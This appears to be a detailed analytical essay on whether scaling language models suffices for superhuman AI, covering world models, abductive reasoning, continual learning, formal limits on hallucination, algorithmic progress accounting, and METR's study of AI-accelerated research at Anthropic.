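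JEPA has produced real but modest results. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that Meta's V-JEPA 2 trained on over a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot video. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that the model controlled robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the robot data. The arms could reach for objects, grasp them, and move them elsewhere, though the model hadn't been trained on those tasks. LeWAM, from October 2026, raised the success rate on tasks with a lot of physical contact from 28.6% for earlier JEPAs to 89.7%, and on long tasks from 10.9% to 46.2%. In imitating demonstrations, though, it was only competitive with established methods.

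Other tests raise doubts about how well the approach scales. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared video models trained with and without a JEPA-like objective. The objective improved results on unfamiliar kinds of video at both model sizes tested. On familiar kinds, it had mixed effects on the smaller model and made the larger one worse, though each model was trained only once. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes a benchmark from May on which current world models were brittle. It also notes that AMI Labs had raised \$1.03 billion and had no product.

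Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve...* that LeCun and Randall Balestriero announced at the end of October that a small model had formed a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. That would be good evidence that LLMs are an inefficient way to learn about the world, but it would not show that a larger LLM can't learn the same things.

World models can also be scaled. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a transformer world model trained on text, images, video and 3D scenes. World Labs reports that the model improves with more training compute and expects this to continue. Atlas generates images and video, the approach LeCun rejects.

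A fair experiment would train generative and JEPA models of several sizes on the same video and hours of robot data, then test the robots on chores in homes that neither design had seen. If the generative model's failures fell steadily with size, LeCun would be wrong about the recipe. If they stopped falling while the JEPA robots kept improving, he would probably be right. Even then, the scaling-alone claim might hold, because it concerns cognitive tasks, and an AI that fails at household chores could still outperform every lawyer. The claim would fail if work such as engineering or laboratory science required a grasp of the physical world.

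### Inventing axioms

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that LLMs lack abduction, the kind of reasoning that guesses at what would explain a fact. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) distinguishes abduction from deduction and induction, following the philosopher Charles Peirce, who explained the difference with a bag of beans. If every bean in the bag is white and a handful came from the bag, we can deduce that the handful is white. If handful after handful from the bag is white, we infer by induction that all its beans are. If we know that the bag holds white beans and find a white handful on the table, we may guess by abduction that the handful came from the bag. In science, such a guess is sometimes a new axiom.

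Zahavy argues that LLMs have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but can't make the abductive jump to new axioms. His main example is general relativity. Very little data contradicted Newton's theory when Einstein began, so a search for the most compact description of the data would have given little reason to replace it. Einstein couldn't deduce the new axioms either, because deduction starts from axioms. He imagined a person in free fall, who would feel no weight, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. On Zahavy's account, this step required a simulated physical experience, which LLMs lack. He proposes physically consistent world models as the remedy, which aligns him with LeCun.

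The mathematical results of 2026 don't refute Zahavy's claim. Zahavy expects LLMs to be good at deduction, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis deduces it from axioms that mathematicians already accept.

Several replies dispute that the jump needs a body. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, summarize two of them. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later reached the equations of general relativity by a mostly deductive route, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory. This shows that the theory has another entrance, but quantum field theory didn't exist in 1915. Farmer suggests that some jumps consist of recognizing that two things are the same. In Newton's theory, a falling object obeys

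$$m_{\text{inertial}}\,a=m_{\text{gravitational}}\,g,$$

where the first mass measures resistance to acceleration and the second measures the pull of gravity. Everything falls at the same rate because the two masses are equal, which in Newton's theory is a coincidence. Einstein treated them as one quantity. Anyone who has the equation can notice that, with or without a body.

Balani and Panda add the case of Max Planck, who didn't have to imagine any bodily experience to solve a problem in classical physics. The theory implied that a hot object should radiate infinite energy at high frequencies. In 1900 Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy only in units of $E=h\nu$, where $\nu$ is the frequency and $h$ is a new constant. High-frequency radiation then requires large units, which are seldom available, so the predicted energy is finite.

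They then argue that what LLMs really lack is any consequence for being wrong. In their account, Planck gave up the classical assumption because he couldn't keep it without consequences, while a false belief has none for an LLM with fixed parameters, however large the error. As evidence, they cite a test in which accuracy fell from 100% to 17% as causal problems got harder, while the spread of the model's output probabilities hardly changed. That is a real weakness, but it doesn't show that a model can't change its assumptions, and RL does penalize errors during training. Their account also understates the part that data played in Planck's change of assumption. He first found a formula that fitted new measurements, and introduced the energy units while trying to derive it.

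Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, doubts that the jump is a single ability. Alan Turing invented his abstract machine by treating a clerk who follows rules as a mathematical object. Andrey Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai borrowed entropy from physics to solve a classification problem in pure mathematics. Évariste Galois created group theory to find out which equations have solutions in terms of roots. Skill at one may not carry over to another. Gangloff thinks that current systems are best at searching for an object of a kind that someone has already specified, and that they would be unable in principle to invent a new kind if they can only recombine what they know. Gangloff regards whether they can only recombine as an open empirical question.

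### Fourteen models and 259 puzzles

To test part of the argument, Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato built 259 puzzles for *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026). In each puzzle, a model has to complete a partly described structure, and the most natural completion is wrong.

The simplest puzzle has a hidden set with one marked item, and an operation on the set that leaves the marked item alone and undoes itself if applied twice. The natural completion is a set that contains only the marked item. The researchers then require the operation to move something and limit the set to at most three items. The only solution, apart from the choice of names, is the marked item plus two others, not mentioned in the original description, that swap places. A random choice among the permitted completions would be right 3 times in 25.

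To check that the models had a default to abandon, the researchers also gave each model the puzzles without the extra rules. On the main set of puzzles, GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the natural completion in 106 of 108 attempts without the rules, and the correct completion in 159 of 162 attempts with them.

Together, the 14 models gave the excluded completion only once in 13,300 answers, but a model can avoid that default and still be wrong. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which answer without written reasoning, broke at least one rule in 2,385 of 2,416 answers.

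The experiment refutes the idea that LLMs can't leave their default answer when the rules exclude it, but it doesn't test the rest of what Einstein did. The researchers supplied the rules that excluded the default and the form of the answer, while Einstein had to work out which of Newton's assumptions to drop and what kind of mathematics to replace them with. They also didn't test what would make a model start looking for a new theory, or how it would judge one before the evidence came in. The puzzles aren't hard for a computer. For six of them, a program that tried every possibility needed no more than 2.1 seconds.

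A model trained only on text from before 1905 could test this more directly, but so little text survives from that time that the model would have to be small, and its failure would prove little. Watching whether specialists adopt a definition or axiom that a model proposed without anyone asking for one of that kind may be more informative. One clear case would refute the claim that LLMs are structurally incapable of the jump. Repeated failures by much larger models would make the claim more plausible but could not prove it, since a still larger model might succeed.

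### Learning on the job

Unlike LeCun and Zahavy, who are concerned with what a model can learn, Richard Sutton and Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that LLMs don't keep learning as they work. A person gets better at a job by doing it, while an LLM's parameters stay fixed after training.

Sutton gave the more radical version on Patel's podcast in September 2025. He argued that an LLM learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. It has no goal that would make one action better than another, and the results of its actions don't change it. He thinks an agent that learned continually from its own experience wouldn't need a separate training phase, so LLMs are a poor starting point.

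Patel accepted more of the current approach. In an essay that June, he wrote that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get LLMs to help with his podcast. They did many of the tasks fairly well, but he couldn't teach them his preferences as he could an employee. He compared the problem to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. He argued that no notes would be good enough for this to work. He gave even odds that AI would be able to learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

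A related complaint is that models need far too many examples. Transformer's reporter learned to drive in Florida with 50 hours of supervised practice, or 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's system has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads, over 130,000 times as far, and billions more in simulation. The ratio for language is similar. By a common estimate, a child has heard about 100 million words by the early teens, while a training set of 15 trillion tokens contains about 11 trillion words, or 110,000 times as many.

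These ratios somewhat exaggerate the difference. The new driver had already spent 16 years learning how objects move, with a brain that evolution shaped for the task. The language model also learns much more than the child does, including most of what people have written about chemistry and law.

Still, a larger model won't close a gap of this size by itself. In the Chinchilla formula, the penalty for finite size disappears if the model is infinitely large, which leaves only the penalty for finite data. Such a model would reach Chinchilla's loss when

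$$\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}=0.247,\qquad D\approx3.2\times10^{11}.$$

That is 320 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, a little over a fourfold reduction. With the corrected constants, the reduction is about sevenfold. So if the formula holds that far beyond the models it was fitted to, the critics have a strong case about learning from few examples, on the narrow reading of the scaling-alone claim.

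The best reply is that a model can learn without changing its parameters, by taking in new information through its context window and using it straight away. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in about as few actions as people need. Larger models with more RL have become much better at this kind of learning from very few examples. The critics' claim that LLMs can't learn quickly no longer holds for small, self-contained tasks.

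The claimed limitation is more plausible for long tasks. A context window of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words. Someone who talked at 150 words a minute for eight hours a day would fill it in about ten working days, while an experienced employee can draw on years of work. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that models also make effective use of much less text than their windows hold, partly because long documents are rare in training. A model can write notes to read later, but Patel objects that this depends on the model having noticed what would matter. In Epoch AI's tests, the models had about as much background as a new employee, and none of them worked at an employee's level.

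Updating the parameters during use would avoid the limits of notes, but training on something new can damage what the model learned earlier, because the same parameters store many things. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A company would also have to check a model that changed every day, and prevent it from revealing one customer's secrets to another.

At the end of 2026, continual learning in this sense is still a research goal. Leading models keep fixed parameters between releases and rely on context, notes and stored records. Meanwhile, developers collect new data and train the next version, so each model benefits from experience with earlier ones. That may be enough for skills that many customers need, but it doesn't help a model learn the habits of one office. David Silver, Sutton's former student, raised over \$1 billion in April 2026 for Ineffable Intelligence, which aims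 to build agents that learn from experience without imitating human data. Transformer reports that the company has no product yet.

Employers could settle much of this by giving a model a real job for six months, letting it keep notes freely, and then comparing it with a fresh copy and with a person hired on the same day. If the experienced copy were hardly better than the fresh one, and this stayed true for the next few generations of models, Patel's objection to scaling would hold. If each larger model gained more from its six months, scaling would be supplying the ability. A new algorithm that updated parameters safely would also solve the problem, but it would probably count as a new idea rather than as scaling.

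### Theorems about error

The critics so far rely on observation and analogy, but Mohsin and colleagues offer proofs. They argue that some errors are inevitable in LLMs of any size, and that hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods, therefore can't be eliminated. The table lists their main results, along with a separate result on what a transformer can compute in one pass.

| Result | Does it bind people? | Can written reasoning or tools remove it? |
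|---|---|---|
| For any list of models, some set of correct answers makes every one of them fail | Yes | No |
| No model can always tell whether a program will stop | Almost certainly | No, but they settle many cases |
| A finite model can't store unlimited facts | Yes | Yes, by looking facts up |
| Learning unrelated facts takes many examples | Yes, more severely | Yes, by looking facts up |
| One pass can't do work that needs many steps in order | Yes, at a glance | Yes, by writing the steps down |

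The first result uses a method called diagonalization, which starts by numbering all possible models and all possible questions. The correct answer to question 1 is then defined as something other than model 1's reply, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's reply, and so on, so every model gets at least one question wrong. Tools don't help, because a model with a search engine or a second model to check its work is also on the list.

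The proof defines the "correct answer" as whatever the model didn't output, not as a fact about the world. A person would also always be wrong if the right answer were defined as the opposite of their reply. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect errors about medicine or history. It also counts "I don't know" as an error, although that answer isn't a hallucination.

A second theorem extends this from one wrong answer per model to infinitely many. The printed proof has an error. In it, the number of the model to contradict on question $k$ is the remainder when $k$ is divided by $k+1$, which is always $k$, so each model is contradicted only once. The theorem is still true, because contradicting the models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on returns to each of them infinitely often.

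Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input. Mohsin and colleagues show that any model must get infinitely many such questions wrong. If a model got only a finite number wrong, adding a table of corrections would produce a program that solves the problem Turing proved unsolvable.

A short program can search for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Knowing whether it stops requires knowing whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, so such questions can be hard for people too. Expecting people to escape the theorem requires agreeing with Penrose that minds do things no computer can. Even if a model fails on infinitely many questions, those can still be a tiny share of the questions anyone asks. A model can run a program, or prove that a particular loop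 ends, and it can decline to answer when neither works.

The third result limits how many answers a model can store. There are $2^m$ ways to answer $m$ unrelated yes-or-no questions, but fewer than $2^{c+1}$ descriptions of at most $c$ bits. If $m$ is more than $c+1$, some sets of answers therefore can't be stored in any model that takes $c$ bits to describe. The largest K2-Horizon model has 375 billion parameters, or about 6 trillion bits at 16 bits each. However, a model that can search a database doesn't need to store the database in its parameters.

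Mohsin and colleagues also claim that learning $m$ unrelated yes-or-no facts, with an error of at most $\epsilon$ and confidence $1-\delta$, requires a number of examples that grows at least as fast as

$$\frac{m}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{m}{\delta}.$$

For a million facts, an error of 1% and 95% confidence, this comes to about 170 billion examples, leaving out constant factors. The proof doesn't show that a learner needs this many, because it relies on a bound for how many are enough. If the examples contain no mistakes, a learner can memorize each fact when it first appears. If the facts are drawn at random, seeing all million at least once takes about 14 million examples on average, though noisy text requires more repetition.

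LLMs do have trouble with rare facts. Mohsin and colleagues cite tests in which accuracy was above 90% for questions about famous people and below 40% for obscure ones. People know even fewer of these facts, but most would admit when they don't know an answer, while models often guess. Mohsin and colleagues attribute part of this guessing to how developers score models. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, a model does better on average by guessing, even with only a 10% chance of being right. Changing the scoring would help reduce guessing, and it doesn't require a new kind of AI.

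They stress that the diagonalization results don't depend on the architecture or the training method. This makes the results weaker support for the claim about scaling alone, because a limit that applies equally to LLMs, JEPA and whatever comes later isn't a reason to think that LLMs need replacing.

### One pass through a transformer

Results about a single pass are specific to transformers, so they could in principle show that LLMs need replacing. Each layer of a transformer does a lot of work in parallel, but the number of layers is fixed, so a pass takes the same number of sequential steps for a short problem as for a long one.

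Scaling may not be enough for a transformer to work out in one pass where a ball hidden under one of five cups ends up after an arbitrarily long list of shuffles. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that, with the limited precision of real hardware, a simple class of circuits with a fixed number of layers can compute anything a transformer computes in one pass. Most computer scientists believe that such circuits can't solve the cup problem for lists of every length. If they are right, no transformer can do it in one pass either. Adding layers lets a model handle longer lists, but some lists will still be too long.

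People can't track a thousand shuffles at a glance either. They follow the ball one shuffle at a time, and a model can do the same by writing down the ball's position after each one. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that if the number of written steps can grow as a polynomial in the length of the problem, such as its square or cube, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These include nearly everything people use computers for.

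The theorem is about what a transformer could compute with some setting of its parameters. It doesn't guarantee that training will find that setting, or that a model will complete a thousand steps without an error. The limit on one pass explains why written reasoning helps so much, but it doesn't identify anything that scaling inference compute can't supply. None of these theorems identifies a task that people can do but no transformer of practical size can, even with written reasoning and tools. A formal argument against the middle reading of the scaling-alone claim would need such a task.

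## How much of the progress came from scale and how much from new ideas

Language models improved enormously between 2023 and 2026, but that supports the scaling-alone claim only if most of the improvement came from scale. Developers also kept inventing better methods during those years. Researchers usually separate the two by estimating how much of the growth in effective compute came from more physical compute and how much from better algorithms.

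### Hardware, spending and algorithms

An algorithm's efficiency is the amount of compute it needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new method needs a third as much as the old one, it is worth a threefold increase in computing power. The yearly factors that Genewein and colleagues use (1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms) have no obvious shares because they multiply, but their logarithms add up, so algorithms supply

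$$\frac{\ln 3}{\ln 1.5+\ln 2.5+\ln 3}=\frac{1.10}{0.41+0.92+1.10}\approx45\%$$

of the growth. Spending supplies about 38% and hardware 17%.

The yearly improvement in algorithms is uncertain. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate, drawn from many benchmarks, that algorithms have recently become about six times as efficient every year. If that is right, algorithms account for 58% of the progress, and hardware and spending together account for 42%.

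By this calculation, roughly half of the growth in effective compute came from gradual improvements to algorithms. These count as scaling only on the wide reading of the scaling-alone claim, since the narrow and middle readings include only hardware and spending.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

The calculation assumes that a better algorithm is worth the same factor at every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that this is false for the most important ones. Suppose the reducible loss falls as $aC^{-p}$ with an old method and as $bC^{-q}$ with a new one. A new-method run with compute $C'$ matches an old-method run with compute $C$ when the two losses are equal, which makes the new method's advantage

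$$\frac{C}{C'}=\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/q}C^{\,1-p/q}.$$

If the exponents $p$ and $q$ are equal, the new method's advantage is the same at every scale. If $q$ is larger than $p$, the new method's loss falls faster, and its advantage keeps growing as developers add compute.

The researchers compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. A small transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as an LSTM to reach a modest loss, and only a twenty-ninth as much to reach a lower one. Most of the later refinements to the transformer gave small gains that didn't grow with scale. The separately measured gains, including the one from replacing LSTMs, also overlapped. Multiplied together, they predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but making all the changes at once gave only 7.9-fold.

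Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to a training run of $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for 2023. At that scale, the switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and text contributed 3.7, and everything else they included contributed 2.6. These multiply to about 3,400, and the first two changes account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale.

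This conflicts with the view of Genewein and colleagues that most of the gain came from many incremental changes. Neither side has strong evidence. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the results have to be extrapolated a long way. But the two big changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied the difference in exponents by 25% in either direction. An earlier estimate put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, and many small improvements could account for it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also attributes a huge gain to the transformer and perhaps a tenfold gain to everything else in the core learning algorithm since 2018, but it relies largely on the same research.

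If the extrapolation is right, an LSTM trained in 2023 would have matched a transformer trained on 352 times less compute. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so developers using LSTMs would have been about four years behind. That is a shorter delay than one might expect from doing without the transformer, the most important idea in the field, but it would have kept growing.

### Why the shares are unstable

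When an algorithm's value depends on scale, the question of how much each contributed has more than one correct answer. Suppose a new method doubles efficiency at today's compute but improves it 20-fold at a hundred times as much. Taking the old method on today's compute as 1, effective compute in the four possible cases is:

| | Today's compute | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 1 | 100 |
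| New method | 2 | 2,000 |

If the developer buys the chips first, the method then contributes a factor of 20, which is 39% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If the method comes first, it contributes a factor of 2, or 9%, and the chips account for the rest.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only some of their parameters for each token, trained on more compute every year with no new inventions after the first. Their algorithmic efficiency rises by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but doesn't rise at all compared with ordinary transformers, because Gundlach and colleagues assume that the mixture-of-experts design doubles efficiency at any scale.

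Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, used an earlier version of the same results in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* to estimate how much algorithmic efficiency would have improved without more compute. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025. If training runs had stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, about half as many doublings.

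The gains from reinforcement learning (RL) with automatic checks may also depend on scale, since small models succeed less often and stop improving at a lower level. Forethought thinks this is likely but finds no conclusive evidence. Nobody has measured RL's value across a wide range of compute the way Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer.

The 45% figure is a reasonable accounting of past progress, but it is a poor guide to what would have happened if either compute or algorithms had not improved, because each would probably have achieved much less alone.

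### Which advances count as scaling

The three readings sort particular advances more reliably than they divide up the total.

| Advance | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, mainly more pretraining | Mostly | Mostly | Yes |
| From o1 to o3, mainly more RL | No | Mostly | Yes |
| From GPT-4 to o1, with RL on checkable answers | No | Doubtful | Probably |
| Teams of agents with tools | No | Partly | Probably |
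| DeepSeek-V4's compressed attention | No | No | Yes |
| LeCun's JEPA | No | No | No |

Reasoning models are the most important of the doubtful cases. GPT-4 already had RL, so the later use of RL with automatically checked answers could be called either more of the same or a new method. It was a gradual step if the old method could have achieved the same results with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the switch to reasoning helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though it made answers cost more. Ten times GPT-4's compute is within reach, so by this figure reasoning was a gradual step. But the figure is an average, and a model with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute and no RL on checkable answers probably wouldn't have proved new theorems. If it couldn't, reasoning was a new idea for mathematics, even if it was a gradual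 step for most other work.

This matters only for claims made in 2023, because RL on checkable answers has since become part of the recipe.

Tools raise a different problem, because ordinary software supplies part of an agent's ability when it runs a program or submits a proof to a checker. Counting that help seems fair if the aim is to surpass human experts, since they use computers too. The middle reading covers the extra tokens that agents use, but not the work people put into the software around the model. That work can improve an agent a great deal without a larger model, as with the settings that preserved GPT-6 Astra's reasoning between moves on ARC-AGI-3.

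### The reported design of GPT-6 Astra

In an ordinary transformer, each token passes through every layer once. A looped transformer sends it through some of the layers again, so the network can do more steps in sequence without more parameters. A model with 100 layers that ran half of them twice would do 150 steps.

The Information reported this design two days before Astra's release, according to the Chinese article *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链* from 华尔街见闻. Latent Space called Astra "lightly looped" on launch day without giving a source. The following week, Raschka (2026) still referred to "architecture rumors" in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. In its announcement, OpenAI credited research on pretraining, RL and alignment. In response to the reports, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of computation in current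 leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That would be consistent with either a little looping or none, so the design remains unconfirmed.

If Astra does loop, its architecture has changed, so it falls outside the middle reading. It probably still fits the wide reading, because researchers have studied looping since the Universal Transformer of 2018 and, by Pachocki's figure, an ordinary transformer at most twice as deep as GPT-4 could do as many steps. A model that looped thousands of times per token would be harder to classify, since no practical transformer has that many layers.

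### METR's study of research at Anthropic

By 2026, models were doing a growing part of the research behind their successors. METR spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, investigating how much this had sped up progress at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR looked at results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

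In its November 5 report, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story (Chan and Huamani, 2026), quotes METR's finding that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before. The main public evidence for this speedup is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

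The estimate is imprecise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The case also depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz accepts that one could argue from public models alone that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the latest year look better.

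METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace exactly doubled, then without AI's help it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace.

That attribution is the hardest part for outsiders to check. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could help other AI developers. METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and tokens.

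In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

### What a doubling would mean

Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, argues that doubling the pace of overall progress requires much more than doubling researchers' speed, because compute growth didn't accelerate and algorithms have to make up for it. With the yearly factors that Genewein and colleagues use, doubling the pace means effective compute grows $11.25^2\approx127$-fold a year instead of 11-fold. Hardware and spending still supply a factor of 3.75, so algorithms have to supply a factor of 34 instead of 3. On a logarithmic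 scale, algorithms would be improving 3.2 times as fast as before and supplying 73% of the growth. This calculation is only illustrative, because those factors describe the whole industry and a capability index may not rise in step with effective compute. Cotra's own estimate is two to three times.

Better algorithms require both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of the work, so it takes four to nine times as much work to improve algorithms two to three times as fast. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times as much work, with a lot of uncertainty, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

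Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold speed-up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

If faster research produces better AI, which makes research faster still, progress could keep accelerating by itself. Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that this feedback is too weak to sustain itself. It would have to be five to ten times as strong to do so, based on the data available when he published, over five weeks before METR's report.

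A simple model, not Naam's own, gives a sense of what that means. Suppose each improvement leads to a further improvement $k$ times as large. If $k$ is less than 1, the total is

$$1+k+k^2+k^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1-k}.$$

The improvements never die out if the feedback is strong enough that $k=1$. At a fifth of that strength, $k$ is 0.2 and the original improvement ends up only 1.25 times as large.

Naam also argued that AI progress showed no runaway acceleration. METR's finding that the pace of progress doubled somewhat weakens his position but doesn't refute it, because the pace can double once and then hold steady. Naam's caution about the data applies to both sides, and METR's best data are hidden.

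In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), who studies AI's effect on its own development, takes the METR report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. The pace of progress roughly doubled without faster growth in compute, so a shortage of chips for experiments can't have tightly limited research so far, though it could later.

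Scale-dependent algorithms are another reason to doubt a runaway. Many models of this feedback rely on the ratio

$$r=\frac{\text{growth rate of algorithmic efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}.$$

If $r$, the return on research into algorithms, is high enough, better algorithms alone can keep progress accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. But past efficiency gains came partly from using the algorithms on ever more compute, which a fixed stock wouldn't allow, so estimates of $r$ based on those gains are too high for this case.

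Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show why the error may be small. A company trains a model on $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2025 and a better one on $3\times10^{25}$ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would need $10^{26}$ FLOP to match the newer model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. But the new algorithms raise efficiency only 2.5-fold when tested at the 2025 scale. This correction is much smaller than the one Forethought found over eight years, because compute has less time to grow between comparisons. Davidson is guessing that companies compare their algorithms this often, and asks them to publish the figures.

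### If models find the missing ideas

Suppose an enlarged LLM invents a safe way for models to keep learning while in use, and a successor built on that idea surpasses the best experts at nearly everything. The scaling-alone claim would be false as stated, because the successor uses an idea that current LLMs lack. Sutton could fairly say he was right that they were missing the ability to keep learning. But people would have needed only to enlarge their existing models, which is what many believers in scaling actually expect.

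The dispute would then be more about whether today's kind of model can find the idea than about what the final system looks like. Zahavy's argument that LLMs can't jump to new axioms would matter more than LeCun's about video, because a model without a good grasp of the physical world might still design a model that has one.

METR's report doesn't settle this. As METR understood it, AI couldn't yet make major advances in the core of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this could change soon. A twofold speed-up could come entirely from models that write code and run experiments for people who supply the ideas.

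Better researchers wouldn't remove the need for compute either. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm may look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small experiment if it helps only at scale. So a brilliant AI scientist with little compute, like a human one, could discard an idea as important as the transformer.

### What experts have said about scaling

Experts often seem to disagree about scaling when they have answered different questions. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey with 475 respondents, in which 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The question didn't specify whether more RL or gradual changes to the architecture counted, so the result is clearest as a rejection of scaling without them. Someone who doubts that scaling can reach AGI should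 doubt even more that it can reach superhuman general AI. But the first well-known reasoning model was only six months old when the survey appeared, so the same people might answer differently now.

Ilya Sutskever, quoted in Transformer, said in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an "age of research again, just with big computers". This counts against the narrow reading and probably the middle one. The wide reading could still be correct if the research produced only gradual improvements.

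In 2026, Demis Hassabis gave even odds that AGI still needs one or two big ideas. His alternative was that existing techniques might scale up "with some innovation", so his estimate bears more directly on the wide reading. It covers AGI, not the further step to superhuman AI. Genewein and colleagues, who work at his company, give no probability. They think AI progress might continue far beyond the human level, but that it may equally run into the natural limits of the current paradigm by the end of the decade.

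Companies' hiring shows some of the same uncertainty. The publication Transformer reports that OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, to study new architectures. A more efficient design would be valuable even if the current one were enough, so the hire doesn't mean OpenAI expects scaling to fail.

The most recent forecasts are about dates. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" (November 2026), he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how fast AI had advanced in mathematics. AI that good at research could supply any missing ideas, so his forecast could come true even if all three readings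 are false.

Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expected a longer wait. In "AI researchers debate what we should do next", which Patel published on November 27, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.
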